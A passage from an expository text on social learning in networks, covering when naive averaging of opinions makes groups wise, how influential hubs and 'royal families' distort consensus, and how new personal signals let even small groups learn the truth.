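Neither balance nor out-dispersion is enough by itself. The chain is balanced because, wherever a group borders the rest of the line, the two sides place weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on each other, so no group receives more than four times the weight it gives. But the first hundred people in the chain listen to nobody beyond the hundred-and-first, which violates out-dispersion. Golub and Jackson construct a society with out-dispersion but no balance by treating two rounds of talk in the leader's network as one. Every follower then hears the whole society through the leader, so attention is well spread. The influence weights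 do not change, since s = sT implies s = sT², so the leader still keeps a fixed share of influence as the society grows.

Golub and Jackson acknowledge that their conditions can be hard to check for a given sequence of networks. Out-dispersion also fails whenever there is a fixed limit, such as 150, on how many people anyone listens to, because a small group then gives no attention to the remaining millions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to growing rings of people who each listen to their two neighbours, even though these rings are wise. An alternative condition in the paper's appendix, which limits how much of a group's incoming attention may come from a few outsiders, also fails for the rings. The theorem's two conditions explain why the leader's network and the chain go wrong, but they are a poor test of whether a particular society is wise.

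Bullo and colleagues provide a more usable test for networks with mutual links and equal attention. If c is the largest share of all the attention that any one person receives, then no one's first opinion has a weight of more than 2√c in the society's average opinion after any number of rounds. For example, if nobody receives more than a ten-thousandth of all the attention, nobody's first opinion can account for more than 2 per cent of the average.

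### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that people's signals are unbiased and independent. If their errors are correlated, the variance of the consensus gains a term for every pair of people, as in the formula in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025). The theorem also doesn't account for the possibility that influential people are better informed, which would make their influence less harmful.

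Trust is also fixed, so people keep giving Hana's view the same weight even though it reaches them by every route. Golub and Jackson suggest that a society could learn well if most people came to ignore stubborn or insular groups over time, but their model contains no such process. Someone who never listens to others can completely determine the consensus.

For any real population, the most important assumption is that people talk for unlimited rounds. Bullo and colleagues reversed the order of the limits. They fixed the number of rounds, let the society grow, and asked whether its average opinion approaches the truth. This standard is weaker than Golub and Jackson's because the average may be accurate while individuals are far off, but meeting either standard doesn't guarantee meeting the other.

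The chain passes the test for any fixed number of rounds. At most two people listen to each person, so after k rounds no initial opinion has a weight above 2ᵏ/n in the average. Bullo and colleagues simulated a chain of 100 people who gave a weight of 2/3 to the neighbor on one side and 1/3 to the neighbor on the other. The average opinion stayed near the truth for a time proportional to the length of the chain, then settled on a wrong value. In a long chain of this kind, the average opinion would be more accurate if people stopped talking early.

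In another of their networks, n people all talk to one another, and a hub talks to one of them and to n − 1 followers who hear nobody else. After one round every follower repeats the hub's first opinion, so it makes up about half of the society's average. But she has only n of the n² + n links, so her final influence is 1/(n + 1). Everyone's opinion slowly moves back toward the close-knit group's, and the sequence is wise in Golub and Jackson's sense.

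A third network, adapted from theirs, shows how slowly a growing society can become wise. About a million people are arranged in 20 layers, each twice the size of the one above, with one person at the top. Everyone below her listens only to the person directly above. She gives half her attention to her own opinion and spreads the other half over the bottom layer. After 19 rounds everyone in the bottom layer, half the population, holds exactly her first opinion. In the long run her influence is 2/21, a little under 10 per cent. Her influence shrinks toward zero as layers are added, so the sequence is wise, but halving it takes 41 layers and more than two trillion people. Knowing whether a sequence is wise may therefore be of little use in judging a society of any realistic size.

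The results also depend on people talking repeatedly. When naive people act only once each, one after another, network density can greatly change their chance of being right, according to *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017). Under repeated averaging in large networks, density makes no difference.

### Royal families

Economists had already found that a few widely observed people can mislead a society when people learn from experience instead of opinions. In *Learning from Neighbors*, Bala and Goyal (1993) studied people who repeatedly choose between actions and see their own and their neighbours' results. They used the term "royal family" for a small group whom everyone observes.

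In their example, illustrated here with farmers and crops, an old crop succeeds half the time. A new one succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but farmers think it might succeed only 40 per cent of the time. All of them start out between 50 and 69 per cent confident that the new crop is better, so they plant it. There are infinitely many farmers in a line, and each sees his own harvest, those of his two neighbours and those of a royal family of five. There is a 0.4⁵ chance, or about 1 per cent, that all five royal harvests fail in the first year. If that happens, every farmer sees at least five failures and at most three successes, which is enough to send them all back to the old crop. They learn nothing about the new crop from growing the old one, so they never return to it, although 60 per cent of all the new crops in the country succeeded.

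If the royal family is removed, the farmers settle on the better crop with certainty. Extra links can therefore make a society worse off. Bala and Goyal also found that enough variety in people's initial beliefs solves the problem even with the royal family in place. Someone who is almost sure that the new crop is better will keep planting it despite early failures, the neighbours will see the results, and word will spread.

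Golub and Jackson point out that this cure doesn't work for naive learners. A stubborn farmer keeps producing new evidence, but a naive learner has only one signal, which others dilute as soon as they average it with their own. In Bala and Goyal's model, a connected network and a few optimists are enough for society to converge on the truth, while in the averaging model the result depends on the exact pattern of attention. The royal family is harmful in both models, and it seems to mislead people in experiments too. *Learning in Networks*, by Choi, Goyal and colleagues, compared three kinds of large network and found that the one with a royal family was more likely to sustain an incorrect consensus.

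Bayesian agents are harder to mislead than naive learners. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008) studies people who each choose once between two actions, in a fixed order, after receiving a private signal and seeing what some of their predecessors chose. The paper calls a finite group excessively influential if infinitely many later people have at least some fixed positive chance of seeing nobody outside it. Such a group prevents learning. If there is none, and private signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence, the probability that each person chooses correctly approaches 1 as the sequence continues.

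Excessive influence is a much stricter condition than prominence. A group is excessively influential only if a large part of society sees no choices except the group's, whereas a prominent group needs only a small share of everyone's attention. Suppose everyone sees the choices of the first person and one other predecessor, picked at random. Bayesian agents still learn, because they know that everyone has seen the first person's choice and allow for it. Naive learners who gave the first person a fixed weight in every round would never make this correction.

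Even Bayesian agents can fail to learn the truth when no private signal is stronger than some fixed limit. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) showed that this may happen on a network with a royal family, where people act strategically and observe one another repeatedly. In the early 1990s Banerjee and other economists had already found a similar failure among people who act once, in order, and see all earlier choices. Eventually they copy others and ignore their own signals. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, with the same limit on signals, learning also fails in the most common networks where people see only some of the earlier choices. Naive learners who all hear one another's opinions do become wise, even with weak signals. Their advantage comes from the information they receive, not from better reasoning, since an opinion on a continuous scale conveys much more of a person's signal than a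 choice between two actions.

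## How accurate is a group of fixed size?

A committee of nine will not grow into a committee of nine thousand, so a theorem about growing societies is of little use to its members. They need to know how far their consensus is likely to be from the truth, given who listens to whom. Assume that each member has one unbiased signal, that the errors are independent and that every signal has variance σ². The error variance of the consensus is then σ² times the sum of the squared influence weights. The group is exactly as accurate as a plain average of

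N = 1/(s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²)

independent signals. N is the group's effective number of independent opinions. It equals n if everyone has the same influence and 1 if one person has all of it.

The four people in the laboratory network described earlier have influence weights of about 38, 7, 19 and 36 per cent. The squares of these weights add up to 0.314, so N is about 3.2, and the group is as accurate as a simple average of 3.2 people's guesses. In Hana's network N never exceeds 9, and in the ranked chain it is about 1.7.

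If links are mutual and attention is equal, the link counts alone determine N:

N = n × (average number of links)² / (average of the squared numbers of links).

In a village of 300 people, N is 240 if half of them have 5 links and half have 15. If 290 people have 10 links and the other ten have 100, N falls to about 118. The typical error of the consensus is then 9 per cent of one person's, compared with 6 per cent for a plain average of all 300 signals.

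### How rare is a perfect consensus?

The equation s = sT shows why DeMarzo and colleagues' condition for a perfect consensus is fragile. When all signals are equally precise, everyone must have the same influence, which happens only if everyone receives a total attention of exactly 1, including the attention they give themselves. Ben receives 1/2 from Ann, 1/3 from himself and 1/2 from Cal, a total of 4/3, while Ann and Cal receive 5/6 each. If Ann and Cal each gave Ben only 1/3 and kept 2/3, all three would receive exactly 1 and their consensus would be the plain average, but changing any one person's weights after that would make their influence unequal again.

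When precisions differ, each person's influence has to be proportional to the precision of his or her signal. Writing π_i for person i's precision, the condition becomes

π_1T_1i + π_2T_2i + … + π_nT_ni = π_i for every i.

The averaging rule does not push people towards weights like these. A group that happened to meet the condition on one question would miss it on the next, because who is well informed changes from question to question.

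Golub and Jackson's theorem asks much less of a large society, and small groups also have less to fear than the exact condition suggests. Let s_i* be the ideal influence weights and V* the error variance they give. A line of algebra shows that any other weights give

V = V* + (s_1 − s_1*)²σ_1² + … + (s_n − s_n*)²σ_n².

The error variance rises with the square of each person's deviation from their ideal influence, so small deviations add very little. If everyone's influence is 20 per cent above or below its ideal value, the error variance is 4 per cent above the minimum, and if the deviations are 50 per cent, it is 25 per cent above.

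### When does talking help?

Someone could also average the group's first opinions without any discussion, as Galton did with the cards. *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) uses this simple average as its benchmark. Talk improves the group's estimate if the error variance afterwards is below that of the simple average, and undermines it if the variance is above. Talk optimises the estimate if the variance reaches the lowest value that any influence weights could give.

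Suppose Ann's signal has variance 1 and Ben's and Cal's each have variance 4. The simple average has variance (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1.

| Influence of Ann, Ben, Cal | Error variance | Effect of talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | none |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | improves |
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.667 | optimises |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.31 | undermines |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | none |

If Ben and Cal share the remaining influence equally, talk improves the estimate whenever Ann has more than a third of the influence but not all of it. In the line network, with Ben in the middle, Ann and Cal each have weight 2/7 and Ben has 3/7. The variance is then 1.14, so talk makes the estimate worse.

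"Undermines" here means "makes the group less accurate than the simple average", which the group's members may never see. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, talking reduces Ben's and Cal's variances from 4 to 1.31. Only Ann, whose variance rises from 1 to 1.31, would have been more accurate if she had ignored the others.

If everyone is equally accurate, talk can't improve on the simple average, because that is already the best estimate. Tian and colleagues prove that if accuracy differs, talk improves the estimate whenever people of equal accuracy have equal influence and, in every other pair, the more accurate person has more influence, by a factor no greater than the ratio of their precisions. Ann's precision is four times Ben's, so to meet this condition she must have more influence than he does, but at most four times as much.

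Giving more accurate people more influence does not always make a group more accurate than a simple average. If the variances are 4, 5 and 6, the simple average has a variance of 1.67, while adopting the best member's opinion gives 4. With variances of 1, 4 and 9, however, any unequal weights that follow the order of accuracy beat the simple average. The best person alone has a variance of 1, the average of the best two has 1.25 and the average of all three has 1.56. Every set of weights in the right order is a mixture of these three arrangements, and its variance is at most the weighted average of theirs, which is below 1.56 unless all three people have equal weight.

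The wrong order, by contrast, always does harm. If less accurate people have more influence, talk undermines the estimate whatever the variances are.

A few people can hold all the influence without damaging the result. In an example from the paper, four people have variances of 3, 24, 20 and 2, and the simple average has a variance of 3.06. If the first and last share all the influence equally, the variance is 1.25. The best possible weights for all four give 1.08, so the two poorly informed people could have contributed very little. Talk still helps even if the first person has more influence than the last, who is more accurate.

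In a growing society where no signal's variance exceeds some β, the sequence is wise if the consensus beats the simple average at every size. The simple average of n signals has a variance of at most β/n, so the consensus has a variance below β/n, which tends to zero. The converse does not hold. In a growing society of equally accurate people, half with 5 links and half with 15, the error variance of the consensus is always 25 per cent above that of the simple average. Talk therefore makes the estimate worse at every size, but the sequence is wise because the variance still tends to zero.

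### Position and susceptibility

Whether accurate people end up with more influence depends on where they sit and how easily they change their minds. Tian and colleagues separate the two. A person's susceptibility, γ_i, is the total weight he or she gives to other people's opinions. Centrality, c_i, is the influence the person would have if everyone divided their attention among others in the same proportions as now but gave no weight to their own opinion. The result is that

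s_i is proportional to c_i/γ_i.

This is because people pass on influence only through the attention they give to others. Person i passes on s_iγ_i, and these amounts satisfy the same equation as the centralities, so the two are proportional. Ann, Ben and Cal have centralities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and susceptibilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Dividing each centrality by the corresponding susceptibility gives 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2, which become 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, as before, when scaled to sum to 1.

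If everyone is equally central, influence depends only on susceptibility. Talk then produces the best estimate exactly when susceptibility is proportional to error variance, so a person whose signal has four times the variance of another's should give four times as much weight to others. If Ann, Ben and Cal all talked to one another and each split the weight they gave to others equally, susceptibilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 would give them the ideal weights in the table.

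Researchers who study expert panels have suggested that discussion can help because accurate people tend to resist persuasion more. In an unequal network, greater resistance among accurate people is neither necessary nor sufficient for discussion to help. On the line, for example, Ann and Cal have a susceptibility of 1/2 and Ben has 2/3. If Ben's signal has variance 4 and theirs have variance 1, the more accurate people are also the more resistant. The consensus still has a variance of 0.90, compared with 0.67 for the simple average, because Ben's central position raises his influence more than his susceptibility lowers it. The consensus would reach the lowest possible variance only if Ben were eight times as susceptible as Ann and Cal, for example if he gave his own opinion no weight and they gave theirs 7/8.

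These results could help the moderator of a Delphi panel, who collects anonymous estimates from experts, gives them information about the group's estimates and asks for revisions. The moderator can measure susceptibility from the revisions. An expert who starts at 40, hears an average of 60 from the others and moves to 45 has a susceptibility of 1/4. The moderator may also decide which experts see each other's estimates. If these links are mutual and each expert pays equal attention to the others they see, an expert's centrality is proportional to their number of links. Tian and colleagues suggest adjusting the links as the susceptibilities become visible. The moderator still has to know who is accurate, since an expert who resists revising may just be obstinate.

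### Can people find the right weights themselves?

Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, studied a group without a moderator. Each person divides attention among the others in fixed proportions but chooses their self-confidence, the weight they put on their own current opinion. One randomly chosen person at a time changes this weight to the value that would minimise the error variance of their own final opinion, given everyone else's current choices.

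These selfish adjustments lead to the best possible pooling of the group's signals, with probability 1 and from any starting point. As long as nobody gives their own opinion a weight of 1, everyone ends up with the same consensus, so they all want it to be as accurate as possible. An accurate person who raises her self-confidence to protect her own estimate also improves everyone else's.

In the paper's numerical example, four people have signals with standard deviations of 0.32, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.29. The third is the least accurate but the most central, and so has the most influence, about 31 per cent, if all four are equally self-confident. In one simulation everyone started with a self-confidence of 0.5 and ended at 0.67, 0.72, 0.43 and 0.71. In another, which differed only in the random order of the adjustments, the third person's self-confidence fell to about 0.04. The final influence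 weights were the same both times, roughly 27, 22, 19 and 32 per cent, because only the ratios between susceptibilities matter. The second person became the most self-confident, despite not being the most accurate, to make up for a poor position in the network.

The gain in this example is modest. The error variance falls from about 0.0298 to 0.0272, and the simple average would already have given 0.0283.

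The group can also settle into arrangements that waste most of its information. If two people tie for the most accurate signal and both refuse to listen to anyone, neither has a reason to start, because whoever did would eventually adopt the other's opinion, which is no more accurate. Everyone else's opinion ends up somewhere between theirs, and all the other signals are lost. Como and colleagues show that the random adjustments eventually move the group out of such arrangements, because people who are indifferent between several choices pick one at random.

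The larger difficulty is that, to choose the best self-confidence, a person needs to know how it will affect the eventual consensus, which depends on the accuracy, centrality and self-confidence of everyone in the network. People with that much information would have little reason to be naive learners. The result is therefore better evidence that individual and group interests coincide than that real groups will find the right weights.

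### Errors that people share

All these calculations assume independent errors. Colleagues who trained together or read the same newspaper tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging cannot cancel the part of the error that they share. If all signals have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error variance of the consensus is

V = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.2, the average estimate of a hundred people with equal influence has an error variance of 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 times one person's. This is about as accurate as the average of 4.8 independent people, and no group with this correlation, however large, could be more accurate than 5 independent people.

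Correlation between people's errors also makes the network matter less. If a hundred people talk through Hana, N is about 8.5. With independent errors, their variance is nearly twelve times that of a hundred people with equal influence. With a correlation of 0.2, the two variances are 0.29 and 0.21, so the hub raises the variance by only about 40 per cent.

Correlation can even leave a group's best member with nothing to gain from the others. In an example from *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, two people's signals have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. This happens if the first person's signal is the second person's plus some noise, like a garbled report of an expert's view. The simple average has a variance of 1.25. The pair does best by ignoring the first person, which gives a variance of 1. If the errors had been independent,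 the simple average would have had a variance of 0.75.

Sometimes the best estimate gives a person negative influence. The same paper considers signals with variances of 2 and 60 and a covariance of 10. When the first person is 1 too high, the second is on average 5 too high, so the second signal helps to reveal the first person's error. The best weights are 1.19 and −0.19, which reduce the variance to 0.48. Naive learners' weights are never negative, so the lowest variance they can achieve is 2, by giving all the weight to the first person.

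Influence weights can be negative if some people move away from the opinions of those they dislike. If each person's weights still sum to 1, such a group can reach a consensus that is right on average. In one example, three people's errors have variances of 6, 1 and 1, and hostility gives the first person an influence of −0.12. The consensus has a variance of 0.80, slightly better than the simple average's 0.89. This does not justify hostility, because the errors are independent, so the ideal weights are all positive and would give a variance of 0.46.

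Stronger hostility splits the group into two camps that end on opposite sides of zero. In another example, the truth is 5 and the three members' opinions end up, on average, at −1.96, 1.96 and 1.96. The variance of their average opinion falls from 1.44 to 0.10, so the outcome is more predictable but further from the truth. This version of the model fits attitudes with a neutral midpoint better than estimates of a quantity. The rows of its weight matrix do not sum to 1, so the members would move away from the true value even if they all started there.

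### Biased groups

A bias is an error that persists on average, such as a habit of overestimating costs. The expected squared error of the group's estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, and adding people reduces only the variance. If everyone tends to guess 5 too high and each signal has a variance of 100, one person's expected squared error is 125. Weighting a hundred people equally reduces it to 26, and weighting a million equally reduces it to about 25. Changing the influence weights doesn't reduce the bias either, because the weights sum to 1 and any weighted average of fives is 5.

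If people's biases differ, the weights do matter. Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, worked out how susceptible each person should be to make the group's bias as small as possible. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people keep returning to their first opinion. In each round person i moves to

a_i × (the average of what i hears) + (1 − a_i) × (i's first opinion),

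where a_i is the person's susceptibility. Opinions usually settle without reaching a consensus, so the authors judge the group by the average of its final opinions. If the network is strongly connected, the right susceptibilities can produce any influence weights at all.

Biases in opposite directions can cancel completely. If one person tends to be 2 too high and another 6 too low, giving them weights of 3/4 and 1/4 removes the bias. In a larger group, each person can pair up with someone whose bias has the opposite sign, and the group can combine the pairs. People can do this using only what they know about their neighbours, provided that everyone has a neighbour who errs in the other direction. The method fails in an echo chamber, where everyone a person hears is biased in the same direction.

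If everyone errs in the same direction, the group's bias is smallest when the least biased person has all the influence and everyone else is fully susceptible. One can identify this person without knowing the truth, because if everyone overestimates, it is the person whose estimates are lowest on average.

Tian and colleagues (2026) defend putting bias first because a low variance around a wrong value is still a poor result, but doing so can make a group much less accurate. Suppose one person in a group of a hundred tends to be 1 too high, the others tend to be 1.2 too high, and every signal has a variance of 9. Giving the least biased person all the influence leaves an expected squared error of 1 + 9 = 10, while equal influence leaves about 1.5. The paper's method can also minimise the total squared error, which is safer unless the differences in bias are large compared with the noise.

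## Can a small group learn the truth if new personal signals keep arriving?

If each member of a fixed-size group has only one signal, the group can't remove the error that remains in the best average of those signals. But people often keep gathering evidence on questions they care about. For example, a doctor who discusses a new drug with colleagues also keeps treating patients with it. In *Non-Bayesian social learning*, Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012) added such personal signals to the averaging rule and proved that even two people can then become certain of the truth.

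### Bayes' rule first, then averaging

Opinions in this model are probabilities. There is a finite list of possible states of the world, one of which is true, and each person's belief gives every state a probability. In each round a person receives a new signal, applies Bayes' rule to it, and then averages the result with the beliefs that the neighbours held at the end of the previous round. If b_i(t) is the probability that person i gives to some state after round t, then

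b_i(t+1) = T_ii × b_i(t) × ℓ_i/m_i + (the sum of T_ij × b_j(t) over i's neighbours j).

Here ℓ_i is the probability of the signal if that state is the true one, and m_i is the probability person i assigned to the signal beforehand, averaged over the states they thought possible. Multiplying a belief by ℓ_i/m_i is Bayes' rule. The weight T_ii now applies to person i's opinion after updating on the new signal, instead of to their last opinion.

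Suppose a drug works, but Ida and Jon don't know whether it does. Ida treats one patient per round, and each patient recovers with probability 3/4 if the drug works and 1/4 if it does not. Jon gets no evidence of his own. Both start out assigning probability 0.5 to the drug working, and each gives weight 1/2 to themselves and 1/2 to the other. Ida's first two patients recover.

| Belief that the drug works | Ida, after Bayes' rule | Ida, after averaging | Jon |
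|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Round 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Round 2 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.563 |

In round 1, Ida's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or a probability of 0.75, and averaging with Jon's 0.5 brings her to 0.625. Jon averages his 0.5 with her old belief, which was also 0.5, so he stays there. In round 2, Ida's odds rise from 5:3 to 5:1, or 0.833, and averaging with Jon's 0.5 brings her to 0.667. Jon averages his 0.5 with her round 1 belief of 0.625 and moves to 0.563.

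Without Jon, Ida would have reached 0.9 after two recoveries, so talking to him has slowed her learning a good deal. She is also still naive, because she applies Bayes' rule starting from a belief that includes Jon's view, and from round 2 on his view includes her own earlier evidence. The only thing she does correctly is weigh each new patient.

If the signals are uninformative after the start, the rule reduces to DeGroot updating. The model also assumes that people report their beliefs honestly and know how likely each of their own signals is in every state. They do not need to know anything about other people's signals, or even who is in the network beyond their neighbours.

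### The four conditions

Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that everyone's belief in the true state tends to 1, with probability 1, if

- the network is strongly connected,
- everyone gives positive weight to their own signals,
- at least one person gives the truth some chance at the start, and
- no false state looks exactly like the truth to everyone.

Strong connection lets Ida's evidence reach Jon. The paper uses a one-way link to show what can happen without it. Suppose a single observation is enough to make Ida certain of the truth, but she gives Jon's belief a weight of 0.2. Jon is in effect a stubborn agent. He has no evidence and listens to nobody, so his belief stays at 0.5. In every round, Bayes' rule makes Ida certain, and averaging with Jon's belief then lowers hers to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If she had ignored him, she would have been certain after one round. If instead Jon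 listened to Ida and she listened to nobody, both would learn the truth, so strong connection is sufficient but not always necessary.

The second condition keeps evidence flowing in. If nobody gave weight to their own signals, the group would only be averaging its starting beliefs.

The third is needed because Bayes' rule multiplies beliefs, and no evidence can raise a belief of exactly zero. One person who gives the truth some chance is enough, even if only a few people hear her and she has little influence on them. Their averages will include a little of her belief, so they too will give the truth some chance, and after at most n rounds everyone in a group of n will do so. A Bayesian agent who has ruled out the truth can never come back to it, so the paper's parallel theorem for Bayesian agents requires all of them to give every state some chance from the start.

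The fourth condition is much weaker than requiring that someone be able to find the truth alone. In the paper's main illustration, seven people sit in a ring and each hears only the next. There are eight possible states, the truth and seven false ones, and person i's signals can distinguish only the i-th false state from the rest. Working alone from equal starting beliefs, person 7 would rule out one false state and assign probability 1/7 to each of the other seven states, including the truth. In the ring, all seven people become certain of the truth.

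However, information that exists only in the combination of two people's signals is lost. In the paper's third example, two people each see heads or tails in every round. In one state their results always match, and in the other they always differ. But each person alone sees a fair coin in both states, so Bayes' rule never changes either belief, and the two average their starting beliefs and settle on an arbitrary number. They could identify the state after one round by telling each other what they saw, but the model only lets them exchange beliefs, and unchanged beliefs reveal nothing about the results. Bayesian agents who could exchange only beliefs would also fail to learn the state.

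### Why beliefs reach the truth

The proof follows the group's average belief in the truth, using the influence weights s. The averaging step leaves this number unchanged, because s = sT. The Bayes step raises it on average. When Ida is at 0.5, for example, a patient takes her to 0.75 with probability 3/4 and to 0.25 with probability 1/4, which is 0.625 on average. In general, the expected proportional gain from one signal is the sum, over all the signals a person might see, of

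(ℓ − m)²/m,

where ℓ is the signal's true probability and m the probability the person gives it. The gain is zero only if the person's forecast of the next signal is exactly right.

An average of probabilities cannot rise above 1, so the expected gains must shrink to zero. Each person's gain is weighted by his or her influence and self-weight, which the first two conditions make positive, so each of these gains must shrink to zero too. The gains would also stop if belief in the truth fell to zero, but Jadbabaie and colleagues rule this out by applying the same reasoning to the logarithms of the beliefs. Everyone's forecasts of their own next signal must therefore become correct.

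A person can forecast the next signal correctly without knowing the truth. Suppose the true recovery rate is 50 per cent, and a doctor is evenly divided between two false theories, that it is 25 per cent and that it is 75 per cent. She correctly gives the next patient a 50 per cent chance of recovery. But she gives two recoveries in a row a probability of (1/16 + 9/16)/2, or about 31 per cent, when the true figure is 25. The paper shows that forecasts any number of rounds ahead must also become correct. For every person, some sequence of signals is more likely under the truth than under any false state that person can tell apart from it. To forecast that sequence correctly, the person must give those states zero probability.

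So Ida's belief that the drug is useless approaches zero. Her belief is an average that includes Jon's, and an average of non-negative numbers can approach zero only if every number in it does. Jon's belief in that state must therefore approach zero too, although his own signals give no evidence about it, and the same goes for anyone Jon listens to. In a strongly connected network this chain reaches everybody, and the fourth condition ensures that somebody can rule out each false state.

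### Why influential people cannot block learning

When each person has only one signal, Hana, the hub through whom everyone else talks, distorts the consensus however large her network becomes. If personal signals keep arriving, Jadbabaie and colleagues' theorem implies that her network will learn the truth, even if she has no useful evidence and only one obscure member has any. At first, the others may well move away from the truth and towards her. But she also listens to them, so her belief comes to depend on theirs, and only the informed member's evidence keeps moving anyone's belief in a consistent direction.

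In a simpler case, each member of a group collects k signals about some number and averages them before anyone talks. Their first opinions have error variance σ²/k, so the consensus has error variance σ²/(N × k), where N is the effective number of independent opinions. For a hundred people who talk through Hana, N is only about 8.5, but their error still approaches zero as k grows. Unequal influence wastes a fixed share of the evidence, and the group can make up for that by collecting more signals.

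This is compatible with Golub and Jackson's theorem that a growing society becomes wise only if nobody's influence stays large. Each person in their model receives only one signal, so adding people is the only way to gain evidence, and the error in an influential person's signal permanently distorts the group's belief. In the model of Jadbabaie and colleagues, people keep receiving signals. Influence is just as unequal, but the errors in each person's signals cancel over time.

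The result depends on evidence arriving forever, people interpreting it correctly, and the truth staying fixed. Golub and Jackson's model, in which people receive no new signals after the first, fits a jury that has heard all the testimony or a village guessing at a one-off event.

### Which rules of thumb work?

The theorem might have depended on averaging probabilities, which is only one way to combine beliefs. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, started from general assumptions about how people treat their neighbours' views and worked out which rules satisfy them. The main assumption is imperfect recall, which means that people take their neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of what the neighbours know and ignore how those beliefs came about. They therefore cannot compare a neighbour's belief today with yesterday's to work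 out what the neighbour has just learned, as a Bayesian would.

Two further assumptions are mild. The names of the states do not matter, and a person's belief in a state rises when a neighbour's does. The remaining assumption concerns how beliefs about different states interact. With at least three states, two natural choices lead to two different rules.

If my probability for a state may depend only on my neighbours' probabilities for that same state, the rule has to be linear averaging, as in DeGroot's model. If instead my *odds* between two states may depend only on my neighbours' odds between those two, the rule has to be log-linear. A person then averages the logarithms of the neighbours' odds and adds the evidence from the new signal:

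log-odds_i(t+1) = log(ℓ_i/ℓ_i′) + (the sum of T_ij × log-odds_j(t) over i and i's neighbours j),

where ℓ_i and ℓ_i′ are the signal's probabilities in the two states. If Ida is at 0.9 and Jon at 0.5, the linear average is 0.7. Their odds are 9:1 and 1:1, so the log-linear average is 3:1, or 0.75.

The two rules can disagree about whether one state is more likely than another. Suppose one neighbour gives three states A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The first thinks A is twice as likely as B, and the second thinks B is twice as likely as A. Log-linear averaging with equal weights makes A and B equally likely. Linear averaging gives them 0.35 and 0.25, so A comes out ahead, only because the second neighbour gives C most of the probability. But log-linear averaging lets one person rule out a state, since the average is zero if any neighbour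 gives that state zero probability. The result that one open-minded person is enough, which holds for linear averaging, therefore fails here. Molavi and colleagues avoid the problem by having everyone start with equal beliefs in all states.

Both rules lead everyone to the truth if attention to neighbours does not fade too quickly and the rule is unanimous, meaning that a person whose neighbours all hold the same belief adopts that belief. For these two rules, unanimity means that the weights sum to 1.

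Suppose instead that Ida and Jon both treat patients, and each adds their own log-odds to the other's, with a weight of 1 on each. Someone who took the two beliefs for independent evidence would do this, and Molavi and colleagues note that Levy and Razin had proposed such a heuristic. Count a recovery as +1 and a failure as −1, where each unit multiplies the odds by 3. If both first patients fail to recover, Ida and Jon are both at −1. Each then starts the next round from −2, and even a recovery brings them back only to −1. They can never climb above −1, and the next failure begins a slide to certainty that the drug is useless. If both first patients recover, the same process makes Ida and Jon certain that the drug works. If the results differ, they cancel and the outcome depends on the next pair of patients. The chance of two failures is 1/16 and the chance of two recoveries is 9/16, so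 Ida and Jon end up wrongly certain one time in ten, however many patients they go on to treat.

Weights that sum to less than 1 cause the opposite problem. With weights of 1/4 on each belief, the effect of old evidence halves every round, and neither doctor's score can exceed 2. That score means odds of 9:1, so neither doctor ever becomes more than 90 per cent sure. Molavi and colleagues prove for a broad class of rules that amplifying agreement may make everyone certain of a false state, while dampening it leaves everyone uncertain for ever.

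Unanimity is not quite sufficient either. Many rules combine the neighbours' probabilities for each state as a power mean,

(the sum of T_ij × b_j^ξ)^(1/ξ),

and then rescale the results to sum to 1. Linear averaging is the case ξ = 1, log-linear averaging is the limit as ξ approaches 0, and ξ = −1 gives the harmonic mean. Learning is guaranteed for every ξ from −1 to 1. Outside that range there are networks and signals for which it fails: below −1 people may become certain of a false state, and above 1 they may almost never learn the true one. DeGroot's rule therefore sits exactly on the edge of the safe range. That should make one a little nervous about a result that rests on people averaging in precisely his way, though real departures towards log-linear averaging would move them further inside it.

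### How long does it take?

Jadbabaie and colleagues (2012) prove that learning happens eventually, but they note that their theorem does not give its speed. The speed may depend on the network's details, and learning may be slower than it would be among Bayesian agents. Molavi and colleagues worked out the exact speed for the log-linear rule. It depends on how informative each person's signals are and how influential that person is.

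Informativeness is the average amount by which one signal raises the log-odds of the truth against a given false state. Statisticians call it relative entropy. For Ida it is (3/4) × log 3 − (1/4) × log 3, or about 0.55 in natural logarithms, so a typical signal multiplies her odds by about 1.7. If the weights do not change over time, everyone's log-odds against a false state grow in the long run by

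s_1h_1 + s_2h_2 + … + s_nh_n

per round, where h_j is person j's informativeness about that state and s_j the familiar influence weight. The false state with the smallest sum is the last to go and sets the speed of learning.

Influence determines how quickly the group reaches its final belief, though it no longer affects what that belief is. Suppose one member of Hana's hundred-person network sees a patient every round, as Ida does, and the other ninety-nine see nothing useful. Hana's influence is about 0.34, and each other member's is 0.0067.

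| The informed person | Rounds until the odds reach about 1,000:1 |
|---|---|
| Learns alone | 13 |
| Is Hana | 37 |
| Is one of the others | 1,900 |

The group in the last row learns, as the theorem implies, but it takes 36 years if each round lasts a week. Giving the same signals to a different person changes the speed of learning fiftyfold, even though the total amount of information stays the same.

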